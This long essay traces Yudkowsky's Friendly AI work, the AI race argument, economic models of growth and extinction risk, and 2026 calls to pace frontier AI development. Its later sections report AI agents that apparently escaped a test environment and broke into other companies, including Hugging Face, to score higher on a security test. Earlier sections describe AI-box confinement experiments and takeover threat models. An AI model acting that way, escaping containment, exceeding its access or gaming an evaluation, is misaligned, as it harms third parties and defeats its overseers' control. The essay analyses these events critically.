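Much of the design deals with mistakes. A machine with the wrong goal would normally have a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as a best guess about what it ought to want, and its programmers' statements as evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that it should pursue A rather than B, and its programmers tell it to pursue B. If they are right 95% of the time, the odds change from 9 to 1 for A to 19 to 9 for B. The AI accepts the correction because it wants to be right. But it must already care about what its programmers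 mean, and they have to get that motive right at the start.

He also described a brake, in which the AI would count the improvements it made to itself while nobody was watching. After 50,000, its score for further growth would drop from +1000 (very desirable) to −100 (slightly undesirable), and it would call the programmers. After 51,000, the score would fall to −10,000 and the AI would stop until they arrived. A clever machine could easily remove such a brake, so the design depends on the AI accepting that it might contain errors it cannot see.

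Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to examine its own code and remove its makers' prejudices. But the AI would already need some values to tell a prejudice from a principle. He knew stories like Bostrom's, in which a machine takes over the solar system to do mathematics, but he thought they mostly came from imagining AIs as human. Anyone who hears such a story can see that the result is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would see it too, though it might not care.

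If all went well, the AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system. Yudkowsky thought that if many superhuman AIs each ruled a territory, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor, just as someone who keeps turning over cards must reach the ace of spades. The Sysop would prevent this, and would offer each person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming a computer-based mind with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He left the final decision about all this to the AI.

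Wired News reported on a draft in April 2001 under the headline "Making HAL Your Pal", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It treated the project as odd but sincere. The institute printed praise from Goertzel and Drexler at the front of the document, though both men already shared many of its concerns. AI researchers in general took much longer to notice. The field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009.

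### The case against stopping

By June 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that a badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone. He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because, like Bostrom, he expected a safe AI to help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology.

He worried that people who had never thought about extinction would panic and choose badly. They might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of eliminating the risk of extinction and a 95% chance of leaving it at 90%, an overall risk of 85.5%, to a plan that was certain to leave a 20% risk.

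He thought Joy's relinquishment was a plan of this kind. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up the technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to do this. He suggested that supporters first try to get every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian uses. If some countries banned AI and others did not, he argued, computers would keep improving until a hostile government, then a small group, and finally one person in a basement could build it.

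Regulation seemed little better to him. A committee would probably demand unbreakable rules like Asimov's because they sound safe, and a court could not check whether a programmer had really understood Friendliness or had only copied its outward features. He preferred to leave the problem to the leading projects, which he expected to have the cleverest researchers.

Yudkowsky argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but do not make Friendliness easier to understand. With enough computing power, somebody could produce an AI by "directed evolution", a process of automated trial and error, without understanding it. Humanity might then survive competition among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". He concluded that people should build Friendly AI soon, before that happened.

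This conclusion relied on his prediction that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming needed for everything else. A careful project would then lose little time to a careless one, but it would lose the race if safety took longer than the rest of the work.

### The belief that failed

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his earlier mistakes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the website Read the Sequences reproduces, he reconstructed the argument that had persuaded him in 1997 that building a superintelligence must be right:

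1. Life may or may not have a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision.
3. People should therefore act as though life has a meaning.
4. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem probably needs a greater intelligence.
5. People should build one as fast as possible.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky had pictured "should" as a force that acts on every possible mind. If that were true, a superintelligence would kill people only if killing them was right.

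He had put no weight on the possibility that human lives matter to people but give a machine no reason to spare them. Suppose building the AI is worth +1 if the true values bind every mind, 0 if nothing matters, and −1 if the machine has no reason to spare anyone. Building it is then a good idea only if the first case is more likely than the third.

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not trust his memory of these thoughts and found rereading his old work too painful. But his writing from 1999 supports his memory on this point. He defended AI by saying that it could have a conscience, and asked his critics whether they were certain that morality was subjective.

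Yudkowsky gave up the belief slowly. By his own account, he began serious work on AI morality in 2000 as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no meaning. This let him study the danger without admitting that his original plan was wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also on Read the Sequences, he recalled that in 2001 he was still patching his strategy with new justifications whenever someone challenged it. His upbringing made it harder to slow down, because he had learned to despise people who tried to look wise by taking a middle position on technology, and any departure from full speed felt like joining them.

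A summary of the same post, *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, traces the change to the idea of an optimisation process, something that steers the world towards a particular result. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any purpose, and a chess program finds winning moves without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile. Greater intelligence would likewise make a machine better at achieving its goals without ensuring that they were the right goals.

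This turned AI from the rescuer into the main danger. People would have to specify the target correctly, and most possible targets leave no place for humans. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. Even those odds were better than the odds with an AI that would almost certainly kill everyone, so nanowar was no longer a reason to hurry AI development.

### Late 2002, in memory and in the records

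In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he fully realised in late 2002 what his 1997 proposals would have done. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He avoided telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in having had no working code, since he had fully intended to write it.

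He explained that he had always known in theory that the project could fail, but had never felt that failure was "allowed to happen". He was like a teenager who drives without a seat belt but would not claim to be immortal. He had compared himself with rival projects, but being better than all of them would not have saved anyone if none was good enough.

The records from those years show a less sudden change. In March 2002, months before the date he gave, Yudkowsky began testing whether people could keep a superhuman AI confined. He played an imprisoned AI in a typed conversation, and another person played the guard. The guard let him out that time and again in July. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can judge his arguments, but he was clearly already trying to convince people of the danger.

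He also remained interested in building an AI. The institute cancelled its Flare programming language in 2003, which fits his account, but in April of that year he told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". In a December 2002 message, which a commenter quoted in 2008, he said he would gladly see others work on improving human intelligence if someone provided at least $100 million a year. He complained that nobody was paying enough attention to it while computers kept getting faster.

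The institute changed even more slowly than its founder, as its tax filings show.

| Years | Official purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI and encourage research on it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it "as necessary" |

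In 2008 the institute even helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, led the project. The institute later made OpenCog a lower priority, and Goertzel left the post in 2010. So "stop" in 2002 meant that Yudkowsky would not write the code until he understood the problem, and he was not yet asking anyone else to stop.

### Legg's objection

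The researcher Shane Legg raised a difficulty with this position in a comment on the 2008 post. He thought that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Anyone who insisted on solving safety first would therefore probably lose to someone who did not, and would have no effect on the future. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

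Yudkowsky replied that safety was not something to add to a finished machine, and that researchers had to stop thinking about rivals to see the problem clearly. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the result would be better.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an AI built by a careless rival, and a careful project will produce a safe AI but has only a 5% chance of finishing first. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10), or 14.5%. If the careful project rushes and becomes as dangerous as its rivals, the chance falls to 10%, so Nesov is right. But if it rushes, wins half the time, and still gives humanity a 30% chance when it wins, the total rises to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show that Legg's argument works only if a project can hurry and still be much safer than the others. In 2010 Legg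 co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI.

### Better reasoners and better research

Yudkowsky had once wanted programmers and donors who already liked technology. He now thought that cleverness had not protected him from his mistake, so he set out to teach people to reason better. From late 2006 he wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started his own site, *LessWrong*. He had told supporters in 2003 that a book on rationality might attract the programmers he needed. The blog partly served that purpose, since many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. Several of its larger donors discovered it through his novel-length *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online from 2010.

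He also wrote for academics. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft chapter for a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, Yudkowsky (2006) began by remarking that few people would prefer to destroy the world, and that those who did destroy it would probably be surprised by what they had done. He drew much the same lesson from his own past.

Outsiders soon saw the institute as working to reduce danger. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI. Its writer, who worked for a group that evaluates charities, knew the institute only from the two blogs and a conversation with its president. In 2011 the Singularity Institute claimed that its research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced AI beneficial.

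In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on *LessWrong* in May 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He considered existential risk a fairly promising cause, but thought the institute already had more money than its case supported and had neglected AI that works as a tool, giving people advice without acting on its own.

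The institute sold its annual conference in late 2012. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned mainly to mathematical research. It still expected to do the essential work itself. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said in October that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

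In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because ideas about safe AI might also help people build unsafe AI. At the end of 2020 it reported that its main recent line of research had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on *LessWrong* that humanity would probably not solve the problem in time, and that people should at least try to improve the odds a little.

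### The appeal to the public

Yudkowsky had feared in 2001 that a public panic would produce unworkable laws. He changed his mind about the public after ordinary people began to use chatbots. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained on 29 March in a *Time* article headed "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

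He wrote that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. To enforce it, countries would track the specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

In the article he also explains why he was addressing people outside the industry. Friends had told him that when outsiders first heard AI might kill everyone, they often said that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade AI researchers. The day after the article appeared, a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing, and some people in the room laughed.

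Some readers took the remark about air strikes as encouraging violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, and that attacks by private individuals would achieve nothing. In 1999 he had said much the same about nanotechnology researchers.

The ban was close to what he had called impossible in 2001, but some of the facts had changed. Leading AI systems now needed thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories could make, and inspectors could find a building full of them more easily than a programmer in a basement. The old difficulty remained, because better methods would keep reducing the number of chips required. He also had not found the social unity he had accused Joy of assuming, but he was now certain enough of disaster to prefer a plan that would probably fail.

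In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of its own research. Its main reasons were that it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and that the public had been more willing to listen in 2023 than MIRI had expected.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. Their argument has three main parts.

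First, engineers build modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, not by designing it line by line, so nobody knows what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky had worried about "directed evolution" in 2001 for a similar reason. Second, good behaviour in training does not guarantee good goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Finally, engineers usually learn from failures, but they could not learn from the failure of a machine that killed them.

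The last point matters most to their claim of near-certainty. If AI improves gradually, researchers may discover bad goals in weaker systems and correct them, as they do with many faults now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to take over is in a different position from one that can, so a method that works on the first is still untested on the second. This is a good reason to doubt any promise of safety, but it does not show that every attempt would fail, since some methods might carry over.

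They propose an international treaty that would put all large collections of AI chips under supervision and ban research into more efficient training methods. The ban addresses the problem that better methods need fewer chips, but it would mean policing ideas, as Joy had proposed.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but reviewers disagreed. The Guardian's reviewer found its argument clear and its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, shared some of the concerns in the book but thought they were greatly overstated.

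Yudkowsky's record was another reason for doubt. A critic had already argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. The critic later said that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's forecast of early nanotechnology is a reason not to take his word for anything. But he could be right about the dangers of AI in 2025 despite having been badly wrong about its benefits in 1999, and readers can judge the book's arguments for themselves.

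Yudkowsky had sceptics long before the book. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer listed him among smart people who believed preposterous things, and recalled that their first interview, in 2008, had gone badly.

### Did the warnings hasten AI?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had met the investor Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, through the institute's 2010 conference.

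Altman's claim is plausible, though he had reasons to tease a critic and to suggest that even the critic had helped. Someone who warns that a machine could kill everyone also implies that it could be the most powerful thing people ever make, and ambitious listeners may remember only the second part. But Legg wanted to build general AI before he met Thiel, and from 2012 the success of neural networks would have attracted investors anyway. The institute probably caused some companies to be founded sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

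The science writer Adam Becker makes a related complaint in *More Everything Forever* (2025), where he argues that Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about superintelligence come from science fiction and lack good evidence. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic*, under a headline that called AI doomsayers "useful idiots", he argues that such warnings help the industry by exaggerating what its products can do.

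A company is unlikely to advertise by asking governments to close it down. But a warning can still help a company, whatever its author intends, if investors believe its claims about AI's power and politicians ignore its call for a ban. Becker's complaint also depends on the danger being imaginary. If superhuman AI is possible in the next few decades, the same companies might have faced less opposition to building it without the warnings.

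### A posthuman future

Émile Torres, who wrote the history of extinction research with Beard, criticises what the movement wants to protect. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements had inspired the race to build general AI. On this view, Yudkowsky still belongs to the tradition he seems to oppose, because he objects only to humanity being replaced by something bad. Torres cites an interview in which Yudkowsky said he would accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed their existence. Yudkowsky added that this was not the choice people actually faced.

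Yudkowsky has been open about these hopes. In 2001 he looked forward to endless growth for every human being "and the new beings we create". He and Soares now suggest that people with biologically enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problem that ordinary researchers have failed to solve. This suggestion revives the project he wanted somebody to fund in 2002.

People can support a ban without sharing such hopes. Torres also opposes the attempt to build superhuman AI, so the two sides could vote for the same treaty, but they would disagree about when to end the ban. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI until someone can build it safely, while people who want humanity to remain human could reasonably want the ban to continue even then.

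## The race argument among AI developers and biologists, 2014–2026

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 depended on predictions that a war with nanotechnological weapons might come before 2015 and that an AI would otherwise arrive around 2020. Both dates have passed, along with several that other writers gave.

### What became of the early dates

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
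| Good: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | It did not happen |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years remain |
| Yudkowsky: molecular nanotechnology | 50% chance by 2010 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Drexler: molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | The same |
| Yudkowsky: nanowar | Before 2015 | It did not happen |
| Joy: assemblers | Quite likely by 2020 | Nobody has built one |
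| Yudkowsky: AI | 2020 | AI writes much of its makers' code but does not yet build its successor alone |

Chemists have made some of the parts Drexler imagined. In 2017 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a molecular machine that they could program to make any of four versions of a product. It works in solution while chemists add the ingredients, and it cannot copy itself.

Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, which left at most a 5% chance that it would not arrive by 2020, as turned out to be the case. One miss could have been bad luck. But he had started from Drexler's date, and Joy had reread Drexler before writing his essay, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Someone who accepted a more dangerous AI in order to build it before a nanowar expected in 2015 would have taken the extra risk for nothing.

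AI did come first, but it came from companies that trained huge neural networks on text and improved them mostly with more chips and better training methods, not from a small team that designed a self-rewriting program and ran it on a rented supercomputer. AI began to help with this work only later. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its successor on its own.

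*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, still lists nanotechnology among the dangers, along with engineered germs and drone swarms. They estimate that once AI systems do as much research as people, AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the systems become about 10 times cheaper to run each year and the available hardware grows about 2.5 times. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They think this could fit a century of invention into a decade, a pace at which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

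Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology because it could help to build defences. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, an AI capable of inventing nanotechnology weapons might arrive before anyone has an AI they trust to defend against them. They acknowledge that AI would speed up research less where it has to wait for slow experiments. Molecular manufacturing would need a great many such experiments.

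### Careful builders and their rivals

The companies that built these systems used a version of the race argument in which AI was both the danger and the protection. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then a Silicon Valley investor, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public years later, in a lawsuit between the two men.

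In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to success first, and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

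OpenAI has not publicly invoked this promise. Doing so would require admitting that a rival was ahead and trustworthy. The rivals mostly exist because their founders distrusted someone else. Altman and Musk did not want Google to be first. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He says a careful company can invent safety methods for others to copy and can make rivals compete to be responsible. He asked people who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they had turned down, and he found that those companies soon took more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before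 others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that it works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

Suppose a careless company working alone has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A careful rival with a 20% chance enters the field, and each is equally likely to finish first. The average risk falls to 30%. But if competition makes both companies cut their testing, and this raises each one's risk by ten percentage points, the average returns to 40% and the disaster may also come sooner. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

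There is some evidence on both sides. After Anthropic published rules in 2023 for when it would hold back a dangerous model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. But Anthropic had also held back a chatbot that was ready in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, and this delayed the race by a few months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Google hurried to catch up.

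### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Economists have asked a more general version of the question: does faster technological progress make extinction more or less likely? Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built a model of this in 2020 in *Existential Risk and Growth*. He later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In the model, the risk of catastrophe in a given year rises with the amount people produce and falls with what they spend on safety. In symbols,

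*h* = *a* × *C*<sup>ε</sup> / *S*<sup>β</sup>

where *h* is the yearly risk, *C* is the production of ordinary goods, *S* is the production of safety and *a* is a constant. The exponent ε measures how quickly growth creates danger, and β how well safety work removes it. If *C* and *S* both double, the risk changes by a factor of 2<sup>ε−β</sup>. When ε is larger than β, safety therefore has to grow faster than the rest of the economy just to keep the risk steady.

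In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why faster growth can still help. One is that a faster-moving society spends less time at each dangerous stage. If humanity must pass through two stages before it is safe, with a yearly risk of 1% in the first and 3% in the second, spending fewer years in each lowers the total risk.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
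| Years in each stage | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of disaster within 20 years | 18% | 33% |
| Chance of disaster before reaching safety | 56% | 33% |

After 20 years the faster society is safe, while the slower one is just entering the more dangerous stage. The faster society looks reckless at that point because it has so far faced almost twice the risk.

The other reason is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety, because they have more to lose by dying and extra purchases, such as a second car, add less to their lives. Risk may therefore rise with wealth and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Stopping growth would leave people with whatever dangerous technology they already had and no better means of controlling it. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically positive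 and "may easily be high".

In the model, speed can also make things worse if haste creates extra danger, for instance because people test new inventions less. In the table, double speed becomes the worse choice if haste adds a risk of more than about 18% at each of the two stages. Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable when danger grows quickly with production and research yields less and less. Wealth also does not help if governments fail to spend it on safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thought this likely, because a country that fears conquest will pay for dangerous weapons however rich it is.

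Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse an acceleration of all technology, including safety technology. Their result does not support hastening AI alone, as Yudkowsky wanted to do in 2000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI directly, assumes that AI-driven growth raises the risk of extinction unless somebody acts to reduce it. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, society should accept very little of this risk, however fast the economy would grow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also gives safety more weight than speed, other things being equal, but acknowledges the case for getting through the dangerous years sooner.

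#### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom returned to the timing of superintelligence in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considered only the interests of people now alive, and compared building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing and disease, people might die only as often as healthy young adults do now and live about 1,400 years. Taking the gamble then gives a longer expected life if

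(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the chance that the machine kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below about 97%.

Bostrom argued that delaying superintelligence improves the chances of survival if safety research is making quick progress. In many of his calculations, the best course was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

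The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. With 80 years instead, the limit would be 50%. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, who were the main concern of his article "Astronomical Waste" and the reason he put safety far above speed there.

### Scientists who began to warn

Geoffrey Hinton had spent half a century developing neural networks, the last ten years partly at Google. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His fear was recent, as he had previously thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further.

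He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, and came to suspect that computers already had the better method. A thousand copies of the same program can each learn something different and then share it all at once, while people explain things to one another slowly. Part of him now regretted his life's work, but he told the newspaper that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

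Hinton spoke to reporters, politicians and the public. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed it, and continued developing AI. Hinton won a Nobel Prize the following year, which gave him a larger audience. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. In October 2025 he supported a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public wanted it.

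The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote a popular textbook on neural networks, went through a similar crisis with less publicity. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he recalls wondering whether to take the book offline and deciding that such gestures would be short-sighted. He thinks even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, since it could help a small group discover an easy way to kill very large numbers of people.

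Nielsen also explains why such warnings are hard to make convincing. A sceptic reasonably asks how a superhuman machine would kill everyone. But if a person can describe a method in detail, devising it did not take a superhuman mind, and publishing it might help someone use it. Szilard had an easier task in 1939 because he could name the element and describe the chain reaction.

### From warning to slowing down

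By July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that society might need time to adapt to what AI could now do.

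A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark). They did not yet ask anyone to use those tools.

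Franck's committee had also consisted of insiders who warned about their own work, but it had to warn in secret. The AI employees spoke publicly and ran little risk of losing their jobs, because Amodei had signed too. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI agreed that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it. Because management was so supportive, the letter was more a request for outside oversight than a revolt.

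#### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had warned about AI for years without wanting to slow it down. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) recommended in *Fortune* more for its remedies than its warnings. It opens with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Sagan had hoped that another species might show people that survival was possible. Amodei thought that powerful AI might be two years away. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises his advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

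In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

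He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Now there was plenty to study, and he thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His point about research is fair, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments three years to prepare the agreements that he now wanted in a hurry.

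He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with China. Altman endorsed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too.

#### How much time slowing down would buy

An extra year is harder to get than it sounds, because the computers and money available for research keep growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a company would reach some level of capability after *t*<sub>0</sub> years at full speed, and spends a smaller share of its resources on getting there, it arrives after *t* years, where

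*e*<sup>γ*t*</sup> − 1 = *M*(*e*<sup>γ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup> − 1).

Here γ is the growth rate of the research that the company's total resources can support, and *M* is the factor by which the smaller share slows the work. Suppose γ is 0.5 a year and the work would take three years at full speed. If the company halves its effort (*M* = 2), the work takes a little over four years. If it cuts its effort to a quarter, the work takes about five and a half. With these invented figures, companies would have to give up about 45% of their work on more capable AI to gain one of the extra years that Amodei wanted, and about 70% to gain two.

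So far they have given up much less. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the delay.

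He also proposed a speed limit on AI that helps to build AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new leading model to develop later ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because the rule has a stronger effect the faster the process runs. If each model had to wait before it could help to build the next, the number of new models a year would be at most:

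| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 6 | 4 |

The rule hardly matters at the slow pace in the first row, but it would prevent the runaway improvement that Good expected. It does not limit how much better each model is than the last, and older models could keep working during the wait. Because Anthropic exempts safety research, someone has to decide which research counts as safety research.

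A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as if there were ten equally likely choices. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to agree on which texts to use and how to divide them into words. A good score also does not show what a model can do or how it would act. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

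### Those who reject the slowdown

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's second essay the cleverest version of a very dangerous idea. In his view, Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. He also thought the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Supporters of a speed limit need an answer to the first complaint, because a government that controls the pace of AI may want to keep the best systems for itself. The second complaint is weaker against rules that apply only to the most powerful models, because small companies do not build those.

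Governments had their own objections. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. It had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express explains. Trying to extend a lead over China made it harder to ask China to slow down.

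Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but does worst if it slows down alone. OpenAI complained that pausing its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether other laboratories were being as careful. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Evaluators inside the companies could make promises easier to check, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies are giving these evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

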